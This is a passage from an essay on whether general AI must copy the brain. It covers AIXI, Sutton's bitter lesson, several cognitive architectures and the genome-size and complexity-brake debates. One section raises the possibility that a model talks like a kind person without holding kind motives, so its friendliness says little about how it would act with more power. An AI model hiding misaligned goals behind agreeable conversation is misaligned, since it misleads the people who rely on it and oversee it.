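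The formula puts no limits on how the agent works inside, so it applies equally to a brain and a transformer. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score especially well, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that human intelligence is specialised for what helped the species survive and is not general at all, and observes that a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess. If he is right, the brain is a less obvious model for general intelligence than it first seems.

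The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined in earlier work. After a history h, it follows the plan π that maximises

Σ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(h) V(π, μ, h)

Here μ(h) is the probability that environment μ would have produced the observations and rewards so far, given the agent's actions, and V counts only future rewards. AIXI therefore considers every computable explanation of its experience, gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the evidence, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

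Suppose AIXI is rewarded for correctly guessing the number of heads in a toss of two coins. For simplicity, suppose there are only two possible explanations, fair coins, which take 5 bits to describe, and trick coins that always land heads, which take 8 bits. The fair-coin explanation starts with 2³ = 8 times as much weight, so the best guess is one head. If both coins then land heads three times in a row, the trick-coin explanation gains weight, because this result has a probability of 1 with trick coins but only (1/4)³ = 1/64 with fair coins. The trick-coin explanation now has 64 ÷ 8 = 8 times as much weight, so the best guess is two heads.

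Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Even if one could, planning would be impossible in practice. With ten actions and ten possible responses at each step, looking 20 steps ahead means considering 10⁴⁰ futures. Legg and Hutter acknowledged both problems and deliberately left efficiency out of their definition.

AIXI shows that a general intelligence nothing like a brain is a coherent idea, but not that anyone could build one. This gap is serious because the necessity claim is most defensible for machines that people could feasibly build. Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a rough approximation of AIXI, described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). It learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man without knowing the rules in advance, but it was still far from general intelligence.

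The definition also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that with a badly chosen language, AIXI might follow one fixed routine forever because it expects terrible results from anything else. Learning well in the real world therefore requires suitable starting assumptions. Brains may have inherited theirs through evolution, but engineers could get them from other sources.

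### The bitter lesson

In a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, who helped to develop temporal-difference learning, argued from AI's history that general methods which can use more computation have ended up far more effective than systems built on human knowledge. He wrote that researchers keep adding what they know about a problem because it helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method overtakes their systems as computing gets cheaper. Sutton concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

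His examples include chess, where Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly through massive search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In Go, programs succeeded about 20 years later by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, hidden Markov models beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned their own features replaced programs that looked for edges or other features people had chosen.

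The speech example is awkward for Kurzweil. His speech systems used hidden Markov models, which overtook rival methods, but deep neural networks later overtook them in the same way. Sutton's lesson also casts doubt on some of Kurzweil's planned additions, such as a module to check for contradictions, since a system with enough training might learn to do this itself.

An advocate of brain-based AI can reply that many of the winning methods were neural networks, which began as simplified models of neurons. Stanford HAI's *The Intertwined Quest for Understanding Biological Intelligence and Creating Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Hopfield network, a model of memory from theoretical neuroscience, inspired the Boltzmann machine, an important early step towards deep learning. On this view, the methods that scaled best shared the brain's basic plan of many simple units learning through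 their connections.

This reply is only partly right. Neither Deep Blue nor the hidden Markov models were neural networks. But Sutton's lesson does not rule out borrowing from the brain. He opposed building in the contents of minds, such as people's ideas about space or objects, and wanted researchers to build in only general methods for discovering them. If Hawkins is right that the cortex uses one general learning procedure, it is the kind of method Sutton recommended. The lesson counts more heavily against copying the brain's specialised parts, but even there it generalises from past problems, none of which required general intelligence.

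Sutton does not think language models clearly vindicate his argument. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use enormous amounts of computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected them to reach the limits of human data and be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience. He also argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and that they have no real goal.

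Some of this criticism applies less to newer models. LeCun explains in his discussion with Manyika that a system that writes programs or mathematical proofs can run or check them and learn from the results. Developers now train models this way, which gives the models feedback that does not come from imitating people. But this method works best when a computer can check the answers, and most such training still starts from a model trained on a vast amount of human writing.

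In the same interview, Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top. So, like Zador and colleagues, he looks to animals for an example of how to learn. His argument gives engineers good reason not to build human ideas into their systems, but it leaves open whether the best general learning method will resemble the brain's.

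### Human-like designs and human motives

Yudkowsky also thought that assuming a brain-like design could mislead people about safety. The assumption is cautious when used to argue that AI is possible. But in his 2008 comment, Yudkowsky accused Kurzweil of also using it to reassure people that AI would be benevolent. It is not cautious for that purpose, because if engineers reach general AI through another design, they cannot count on it having human motives.

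In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described the mistake as anthropomorphism, the expectation of human qualities in something non-human. People often predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place. This works quite well because human brains are so similar, but it may fail badly for other kinds of mind. His example was Agent Smith, a program in the film *The Matrix*, whose face shows disgust as a human's would. People have that expression because of their evolutionary history, which a program does not share.

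The reassurance is more reasonable for whole brain emulation, because a faithful emulation of a kind person would presumably start with that person's motives, although they might change in unfamiliar circumstances. It is much weaker for Kurzweil's artificial neocortex, whose designers would choose its purpose. If Byrnes is right that human motives depend on the Steering Subsystem, a machine could learn much as a person does and still have goals no person would have.

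Human-like behaviour can also come from training rather than brain-like design. Language models can express sympathy or regret because they have learned from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers. Training may therefore make a machine's motives more human even if its architecture does not resemble the brain. But a model can learn how a kind person talks without acquiring that person's motives, so friendly conversation is weak evidence of what it would do if given more power.

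## Architectures proposed instead of a copy of the brain

Researchers who reject the brain as a blueprint for AGI need another one, and AIXI cannot serve because nobody can build it. Most of the designs they have proposed still borrow something from people, usually a mental ability such as reasoning, planning or attention, without copying how the brain produces it.

### Goertzel's virtual parrots

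In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, Ben Goertzel proposed an AI that would learn in a virtual world, which he thought might be a quicker route than brain emulation. His example, as summarised by Proulx (2007), was a population of talking parrots in Second Life, an online world where people meet as animated figures. Each parrot would have its own knowledge and habits, a program for learning the rules of language from context, and a built-in reward for using language correctly. Thousands of people would teach the parrots by talking to them. Goertzel also suggested humanoid characters, such as a baby that explored the virtual world. These would lack the biases that human infants start with but would have far more teachers than any infant.

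The proposal copies some of the circumstances of a human childhood and leaves the design of the learner open. Goertzel was right that fluent machines would arrive before brain emulations, but those machines were language models, which learned without a body from what millions of people had written. Goertzel's company, Novamente, did try the idea on a simpler animal. In 2008 his team described software that let virtual dogs in Second Life learn tricks such as fetching from a trainer's demonstrations, rewards and corrections.

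### From Novamente to Hyperon

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the software meant to learn in these worlds back to the late 1990s. Goertzel's first large system, Webmind, consisted of many separate programs spread over the internet. Its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, kept all its knowledge in one central store, the Atomspace, and let many different processes work on it. In 2008 the company behind it released much of the code as OpenCog, which anyone could use and change. OpenCog was hard to use and too slow to work well with neural networks, so around 2020 its developers began rewriting almost all of it under the name Hyperon.

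The Atomspace is a network of nodes and links. A link can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links, so the system can store a statement about another statement, such as "Ann doubts that Tom is a cat". Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, works by matching patterns. If the Atomspace contains "Sam is a frog", "Tom is a cat" and "Sophia is a robot", a search for "x is a robot" returns Sophia. MeTTa programs are part of the Atomspace, so a program can examine and rewrite itself or other programs.

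On each cycle, Hyperon's original plan for a mind, CogPrime, looks for a procedure that is likely to achieve a current goal in the current context. Several methods contribute to the choice. One is a form of logic that handles probabilities. Suppose a virtual dog meets a visitor who is carrying a ball. Let A mean that a visitor carries a ball, B that the visitor wants to play, and C that the visitor rewards a dog that fetches. The system can combine what it knows about A and B with what it knows about B and C:

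P(C given A) = P(B given A) × P(C given B) + P(not B given A) × P(C given not B)

If 90% of visitors with a ball want to play, and fetching is rewarded by 80% of visitors who want to play and 17.5% of those who don't, the probability that a visitor with a ball rewards fetching is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.175 ≈ 0.74. The formula assumes that carrying a ball affects the reward only through the wish to play.

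A second method breeds small programs by mutation and selection, much as Kurzweil's genetic algorithm would breed settings. A third decides what to work on next by giving every item in the store an amount of importance. Items gain importance when they help to achieve a goal, and the system ignores items whose importance has run out.

Goertzel and colleagues expect these methods to help one another, which they call cognitive synergy. When one method gets stuck, the system converts the problem into a form that another can handle. They based this idea on how different kinds of human memory seem to interact, but they do not try to emulate the mind or brain in detail. They consider human-level intelligence a somewhat arbitrary point on the way to higher levels. Goertzel (2015) had supported this view in *Superintelligence* by arguing that the human brain appears to be nowhere near the most intelligent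 arrangement of matter that physics allows.

Hyperon has not shown general capability. Its success depends on synergy among many components, which nobody has demonstrated at scale. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written after a conference in July 2026, Goertzel explained that every component needs a great deal of adjustment between its first promising results and practical use, and that adjusting dozens of them at once inside a single agent is intractable. He proposed starting from OmegaClaw, an existing agent framework, and letting the system improve itself in small, measured steps under human guidance. He remains optimistic. In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 interview, he gave 2029 as his date for AGI, the same year Kurzweil chose. He still believes that language models cannot reach AGI through scale alone, as he said in the AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms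 Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026).

### Soar

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support any task. Programmers add the knowledge for each task, or the system learns it. The best-known examples copy the organisation of the mind as psychologists describe it, but ignore most of what neuroscientists know about cells and circuits.

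John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created the first version of Soar in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes its parts. Working memory holds the current situation and goals, procedural memory holds if-then rules for acting, semantic memory holds facts, and episodic memory holds snapshots of past situations. Perception and movement connect the agent to the world.

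Each decision cycle has five phases, which *CogRec* (2025) lists as input, propose, select, apply and output. For example, an agent with a five-litre jug, a three-litre jug and a tap might need to measure out one litre. Rules first propose every possible move, or operator, such as filling either jug. Other rules compare the proposals, and the system selects one operator and applies it. The quickest solution is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and top up the large one, which leaves one litre in the small jug. *NL2GenSym* (2025), which uses a language model to write Soar rules from ordinary English, traces a similar puzzle whose best solution takes five cycles.

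Soar was built to handle situations in which its knowledge doesn't determine what to do next. If no rule favours one move over another, it reaches an impasse and automatically creates a subgoal, in which it might simulate each move and compare the results. When it finds an answer, a process called chunking combines the steps that led there into a new rule, so the same impasse never recurs. This reproduces people's ability to work something out slowly at first and later do it without thinking, although people usually need practice and Soar needs only one success. Laird reports that researchers who wanted to model human learning closely had to change Soar so that it learned each rule several times before using it.

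Soar has done well at demanding but limited tasks. In a 1997 US military exercise, Soar agents flew more than 700 simulated aircraft missions in two days, using thousands of rules that programmers had written. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) describes a more flexible agent, which learned words from a human instructor and used chunking to learn how to carry out new verbs. Later versions learned dozens of games and puzzles in this way.

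*Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) points out that Soar agents come without general knowledge of the world, and writing it all by hand has never been practical. *CogRec* works around this with a language model. When its Soar agent reaches an impasse while recommending products, it sends the details to the language model and turns the answer into a permanent rule. The combination is sensible, but its general knowledge comes from the language model. Chunking, the process that creates these rules, will also preserve a wrong answer as readily as a right one.

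### ACT-R and the Common Model

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has parts similar to Soar's but a different purpose. Laird explains that its main goal is to model human behaviour, while Soar's is to build capable agents. ACT-R's working memory is therefore limited to a few buffers, each with room for one small bundle of facts, whereas Soar's has no size limit. As a result, ACT-R constantly has to store intermediate results and retrieve them again, as people do. On each cycle, which represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought, it selects a single rule that matches the contents of the buffers.

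ACT-R reproduces forgetting with an equation for how accessible a memory is, which Anderson calls its activation:

activation = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …)

Each t is the time in seconds since one use of the memory. A fact used twice, 4 and 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ −0.5. A fact used only once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1) ≈ −2.3. The theory predicts that retrieval time is proportional to e^(−activation), so the second fact should take six times as long to recall. An engineer who wanted the best possible memory would not build one that faded like this, although it does keep recently and frequently used facts quick to recall.

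Anderson and his colleagues used ACT-R to build software that teaches algebra by tracking which rules a student has mastered. In a RAND Corporation trial across seven US states, published in 2014, the software made no measurable difference in its first year, but in its second year it moved the median high-school student up about eight percentile points. The result supports ACT-R as a model of students learning algebra. No ACT-R system has shown general capability, and few researchers have tried to build one that does.

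Laird was struck by how much Soar and ACT-R have in common despite their different aims. He, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom had already summarised the overlap in 2017 as the Common Model of Cognition, a proposed outline of any humanlike mind. The outline is incomplete, and *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) would add knowledge of one's own thinking. Descriptions of an agent's abilities and mental processes would sit in working memory, where the agent could reason about them with its existing rules.

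Although the Common Model came mostly from psychology, it may describe the brain at a coarse level. In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues assigned its parts to large brain regions and compared it with several rival layouts, using scans of people doing a range of tasks. The Common Model fitted the brain activity best. But many different circuits inside those regions could produce the same fit, and the result doesn't show that a general intelligence needs these parts. *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026) offers some support for the idea that it does, arguing that agents built from language models have arrived at the same tiers of memory as Soar and ACT-R. But the agents' designers could read about human memory, so they did not arrive at those tiers independently.

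### LIDA

LIDA, an architecture by Stan Franklin and colleagues at the University of Memphis, gives attention a central role. It follows Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which a person becomes conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

A LIDA cycle begins when the system uses its memories to interpret its latest input. Small programs then look for anything important, such as a sudden movement, and group related items into coalitions. The coalitions compete, and the system broadcasts the contents of the strongest to every other module. The broadcast triggers learning in several kinds of memory and brings up possible actions, from which the system selects one. Franklin's team estimated in 2011 that the corresponding human cycle takes 260 to 390 milliseconds, and a LIDA agent with these timings produced humanlike results in a simple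 reaction test.

Franklin's group built LIDA's predecessor, IDA, to find new posts for US Navy sailors. IDA read the sailors' emails, consulted databases, weighed the Navy's rules against the sailors' wishes, and wrote back with offers. Work on LIDA has produced mostly small demonstrations and theoretical papers, none of which shows general capability. LIDA's broadcast could be a good way for a machine to select what is important, whether or not Baars was right about consciousness.

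### Marcus and neurosymbolic AI

Gary Marcus, who criticised Kurzweil's theory for being too general, wants to combine neural networks with symbols. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that networks lacked the ability to use variables. He trained a simple network to repeat binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it tended to answer 1110, because the connections to its last output unit had only learned to produce a 0. A person can use a variable, and so sees at once that the answer is x for any input x.

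In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus called for hybrid systems with a large store of knowledge, some of it built in, and the ability to reason about it using models of the current situation. His proposal copies human thought in using symbol manipulation, which he believes human minds also do. But in *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and Ernest Davis argued that engineers should learn from the mind without reproducing its faults, such as unreliable memory. The proposal doesn't depend on knowing how neurons might store a variable, which is still unknown.

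Marcus has not built a general system of this kind. The most impressive example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which proves theorems by alternating between two parts. A symbolic program first deduces everything it can from the facts in the problem. If this does not produce a proof, a neural language model adds something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line, and the symbolic program tries again. The language model supplies something like a mathematician's intuition about what to draw, while the symbolic program guarantees that every step is valid. In 2024 AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the previous best program had solved 10. An improved version later solved 42 of 50, but it too was limited to geometry.

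This success doesn't show that a separate symbolic part is necessary. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by writing its proofs in ordinary language, without a symbolic prover. The same month, Marcus argued that recent language models had proved him right in another way, because they did better when they could write and run computer programs. He has a point, since programs are symbolic tools and the models do benefit from them. But if any network with access to a computer counts as neurosymbolic, his proposal has become very broad and no longer requires the built-in knowledge and explicit models of the world that he called for in 2020.

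Connecting language models to symbolic tools is common practice. Goertzel (2026), in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, expected this practice to make AI more reliable for analysing business data, where an invented figure can be expensive.

### LeCun's world model

Yann LeCun wants machines to learn how the world works mainly by watching it, as he thinks infants and animals do. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes his design, which has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how possible actions would change it. A cost module scores each predicted state, with lower scores for better states. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

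LeCun compared part of the cost module to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, and the memory to the hippocampus. He was comparing their functions, and the modules themselves would be artificial neural networks trained by backpropagation. The fixed part of the cost module, which would define what counts as unpleasant for the machine, has much the same role as Byrnes's Steering Subsystem.

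The world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A program that predicted every pixel of the next moment of a video would waste most of its effort on details nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA instead uses a network, the encoder, to turn each scene into a list of numbers, and predicts the next list. If x is the present scene, a is an action and y is the scene that follows, training reduces the error

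‖Predict(Encode(x), a) − Encode(y)‖

The system can reduce the error to zero by encoding every scene as the same list, but this makes its predictions useless. Researchers prevent this with extra rules. In LeJEPA, a method that Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, training also pushes the lists to spread out evenly in all directions.

LeCun's system chooses its actions by search, which takes the place of human foresight. It starts with a possible sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the state after each one, and adds up the costs. It adjusts the sequence until the total is as low as it can find, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. LeCun also planned for a faster mode, similar to habit, that needs no search. The system would learn it by imitating its own successful plans.

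V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and his then colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, is the best test of this approach so far. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and the team then trained a predictor on only 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Given a picture of the desired result, the system controlled arms in laboratories it had no recordings from. It picked up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else in 65 to 80% of attempts, a good result for so little robot data. But the team had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, such as the arm holding the object, so the system did not plan the whole task itself. LeCun's 2022 paper proposed a hierarchy of world models to handle long tasks, and making one work remains a research problem.

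LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris to develop world models. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026, which shows investors' confidence in LeCun, but his design has not yet produced general capability, or even a robot that can do ordinary household tasks.

### Chollet and program synthesis

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the French software engineer François Chollet argued that researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by skill at a task, because a designer can supply any amount of skill through built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. To measure it, he created the ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

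His favoured route to AGI is program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits the examples. For an ARC puzzle, the computer might combine simple operations such as "rotate", "fill" and "copy the largest shape". It runs each candidate program on the example grids, discards those that give a wrong answer, and applies a surviving program to the test grid. This method can find an exactly correct program from two or three examples, while a neural network trained on so few would learn almost nothing.

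The difficulty is the number of candidate programs. With 50 operations, there are 50⁵, or about 312 million, five-step programs, and each extra step multiplies the total by 50. Chollet would use a neural network to guide the search. If the network could narrow the choice at each step to the five most promising operations, only 5⁵ = 3,125 programs would remain. He compares the network's part to human intuition and the search to deliberate reasoning. The system would also save useful pieces of successful programs so that later searches could use them as single steps. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, already did this on a small scale, and built up enough reusable pieces to rediscover most of 60 laws and formulas from physics.

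Language models turned out to be good at guiding the search for programs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each ARC puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples, which solved half of a public test set. In December 2025 the company Poetiq reached 54% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly write, test and correct programs, compared with about 31% for the same model without this process. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, founded the company Ndea in January 2025 to develop program synthesis into AGI.

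Results on Chollet's own tests now make it harder to argue that AGI needs a special architecture for this. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports how GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, performed on ARC-AGI-3. In this version, a system has to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out their goals without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Chollet could reply that models which reason at length before answering are themselves searching for a program, expressed in words. He said something similar about an earlier OpenAI model in 2024. If so, the ability he considered essential can emerge from training a large network, without engineers building it in as a separate part.

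### How the designs compare

None of these designs has produced a system with general capability. Each has reproduced one or two human faculties in a limited setting, and the strongest results from program synthesis and neurosymbolic AI came from systems that contain a language model. The table lists the designs roughly from most to least brain-like. Most resemble the brain only in function. Even ACT-R, the closest, is a model of human thinking whose parts researchers later matched to brain regions.

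| Design | Likeness to the brain | Learning method | Strongest published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Human procedures, timing and limits; parts matched to brain regions | Strengthens memories with use; merges rules; learns from reward | Algebra software that raised the median student by about 8 percentile points |
| LIDA | Procedure based on a theory of consciousness | Updates several memories after each broadcast | Humanlike timing in a simple reaction test; its predecessor IDA matched sailors with posts |
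| LeCun's world model | Functions, with loose comparisons to brain parts; artificial neurons | Predicts encoded video by backpropagation | V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts |
| Soar | Functions and memory types from psychology | Turns solved impasses into rules; learns from reward | Flew more than 700 simulated missions in a military exercise |
| Hyperon | Functions, partly from cognitive science | Probabilistic logic, evolving programs and neural networks | Tricks learned by virtual dogs, using the earlier Novamente software |
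| Neurosymbolic AI | Functions: intuition and explicit reasoning | Trains the network; programmers usually supply the symbolic rules | AlphaGeometry's later version solved 42 of 50 Olympiad geometry problems |
| Program synthesis | Functions: learning a rule from a few examples | Searches for programs and saves useful pieces | Poetiq's 54% on ARC-AGI-2 |

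## Whether the brain can be understood and copied soon enough

Kurzweil's route to general AI works only if researchers discover the brain's methods before engineers reach that goal some other way. He was confident that they would, because he thought the brain's inborn design was fairly simple, research on it was speeding up, and computers would soon be fast enough to run whatever researchers found. His critics have mostly attacked his claims about simplicity and speed.

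### What the size of the genome shows

The human genome has about three billion chemical letters. Each letter is one of four kinds and so takes two bits to record, which makes about six billion bits in all. Kurzweil gave this as 800 million bytes and said that removing repetition would compress it to about 50 million. According to press reports of the 2010 talk that provoked PZ Myers, Kurzweil attributed half of the compressed total to the brain and equated that half with a million lines of code.

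In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil estimated that a description of an adult brain's connections alone would be a million times larger than the genome. He explained that genes specify processes that start with much randomness and then organise themselves as a person encounters the world. On his view, the genome limits the complexity of the brain's starting design but not of what the brain later learns.

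Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes is about right, though not for the reason he gave. The best lossless compression programs reduce DNA only to about 1.6 bits per letter, or roughly 600 million bytes for the whole genome. But much of the genome may have no function. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves only about 8.2% of it, which is about 60 million bytes at two bits per letter.

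Myers objected that the brain's design is not in the genome. In his first post, which appears in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he described the genome as a set of molecular tools with rules for when cells should use them. The brain takes shape as cells interact with one another and their surroundings, and biologists understand only a tiny part of this process. Getting from the genome to a brain would require simulating all of development.

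Kurzweil replied in his open letter that he had used the genome only as evidence that the design is simpler than people think. Myers rejected this too in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, arguing that the size of a seed doesn't limit how complex the thing that grows from it can be if later steps keep adding information. He wrote that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems and computer games contain very little information.

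Whether Myers was right depends on where the added information comes from. If K is the length of the shortest description of something, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, then, apart from a small constant,

K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg cell) + K(laws of nature) + K(outside influences) + K(chance events)

Kurzweil's argument works only if the sources of information other than the genome are small or unimportant. Chance events add an enormous number of bits, but an engineer doesn't need to copy them, because a brain wired differently by chance would work too. The relevant laws of nature are short to state. Outside influences are the difficult part. In Myers's processor example they supply nearly everything, since programmers wrote the games.

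Kurzweil had said that the genome limits the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment. The neurologist Steven Novella answered in The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a post on a sceptics' society's blog, that no brain exists without such interaction. The visual cortex needs visual input to develop, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language. Novella sided more with Myers, although he thought Myers had been too harsh and that Kurzweil was right that some technologies are accelerating.

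Novella's examples show that the genome does not fully specify a working brain. They are a weaker objection to Kurzweil's plan, because engineers can also give a machine sights, sounds and language to learn from. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program for training small language models, has about 600 lines of code, not counting the general-purpose libraries it uses, and nearly everything the finished model can do comes from its training data. The genome argument therefore sets a reasonable limit on how much a designer must build in, but not on the complexity of a mind.

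### Why a short description can be hard to find

A limit on the length of the design is not enough to predict how long researchers will take to discover it. A common type of encryption key is only 16 bytes long, but a computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The number of possible files of 25 million bytes, the length Kurzweil allows for the brain's design, has about 60 million digits. Engineers would not search these files at random, and many different designs might work, but their progress would still depend on how good their clues were.

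Biologists published the short description, a nearly complete human genome, in 2003 and filled most of the remaining gaps by 2022. But nobody can calculate from it how a brain's cells will connect. The genome acts through the chemistry of living cells, and simulating that chemistry over nine months of growth is far beyond any computer, even though the genome itself is short. Myers was right about this obstacle, and it is why Kurzweil wanted to scan and study finished brains instead.

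### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves thought that studying finished brains would also take too long. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so it gets harder to understand as they learn more. They called this the complexity brake. They also argued that a map of the brain's structure would not be enough. In an example quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they said that simulating a bird's flight in various conditions would require both a complete diagram of its anatomy and knowledge of how all its parts work together.

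The web page of extracts *Existential risk from AI* quotes Allen and Greaves as saying that Kurzweil's timetable requires much faster progress in understanding "every facet of the human brain". Kurzweil thought that understanding the brain's principles would be enough. He had written in his 2010 letter that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. He argued against Allen that if every circuit were unique, the brain's design would need far more information than the genome could hold.

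Kurzweil used the pancreas to show that a whole organ can be easier to model than one of its cells. A detailed model of a single islet cell, which makes insulin, would have to cover its genes, proteins and internal chemistry. A model of how the pancreas controls insulin and digestive enzymes can leave most of that out. Engineers have since put part of this into practice. In 2016 the US government approved a device for people with type 1 diabetes that measures glucose and automatically adjusts a background supply of insulin without simulating any cells.

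The example works because physiologists already knew what the pancreas does with insulin. They had what Marr called a computational theory, so engineers knew which details they could ignore. Neuroscientists have theories like this for some of the brain's simpler jobs, such as detecting motion, but not for understanding a sentence or planning a career.

Myers and Novella also doubted that the brain's modules really repeat. Myers accepted that the cortex contains broad arrays of similar elements but said each neuron is "as unique as a snowflake", and that the differences matter. The NESS adds that each copy of a module has its own pattern of connections to other regions and to the body. Novella thought the primary visual cortex, whose neurons form an orderly map of what the eyes see, was the easiest case and a poor guide to the regions responsible for abstract thought.

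Their objection is strong against copying a particular person's brain but weaker against Kurzweil's proposal for AI, because Myers also said that the genome does not specify these differences. If they come from experience or chance, a machine could acquire differences of its own, and engineers would need to know only the rule by which it learned them, which neuroscientists have not yet found.

The strongest evidence in 2012 for a brake on progress was the record of neuroscience. In the review quoted by Scientific American, Christof Koch wrote that data about the brain were growing exponentially while understanding grew at a slower than linear rate. He pointed out that basic questions about cortical circuits that Hubel and Wiesel had raised in 1962 were still unanswered 50 years later.

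Novella suggested that better tools might not lead to faster understanding, because in some fields each small improvement might be ten times harder than the one before. The genome project suited Kurzweil's forecasts because the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to read as the first. If research capacity doubles every year but each step takes ten times as much capacity as the last, a new step arrives about every 3.3 years, because 2^3.3 is about 10. Exponential growth in the tools then produces only steady progress.

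His example was speech recognition, whose accuracy seemed to have stopped improving much by 2010. Deep learning soon raised it again, and in 2016 researchers at Microsoft reported a system that made about as many errors as professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone calls. A field that looks stuck can therefore recover quickly when someone finds a better method, although this method did not come from a better understanding of human hearing.

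AI Impacts notes that Allen and Greaves gave only qualitative support for their argument. Without a measure of how much neuroscientists know and need to know, nobody can tell whether slow progress is too slow. Myers made the same complaint about Kurzweil, who had offered no starting value for his exponential growth. Allen and Greaves also expected the complexity brake to hold back AI built from scratch, and the progress of language models since then shows they were too pessimistic about that.

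### Whether a working copy would explain itself

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, raised a different problem in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). Even if a scan produced a working copy of a brain, its makers might have no idea how it worked, and so no idea how to improve it. Goertzel replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* that researchers could study such an emulation much more freely than a living brain. They could record every simulated neuron, disable any group of them, and rerun the same moment with one thing changed.

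In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much they could learn from this kind of access. They simulated the 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three old video games. They knew every connection and could record every transistor, and they analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only *Donkey Kong* from starting. These transistors perform simple operations that the game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors. The methods found a lot of structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information, which engineers already knew from its design.

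The experiment had all the advantages Goertzel described and still produced little understanding, so McDermott's worry was justified, although a chip is not a brain and better methods might have done more. Goertzel had a point too, since researchers with full access to artificial neural networks have explained some of their mechanisms. The owners of a brain emulation could also make it more useful without understanding it, by running it faster or copying it. If it emulated a person, though, they might have to treat it as a person, and then they could not study it so freely.

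### How much computing power a brain needs

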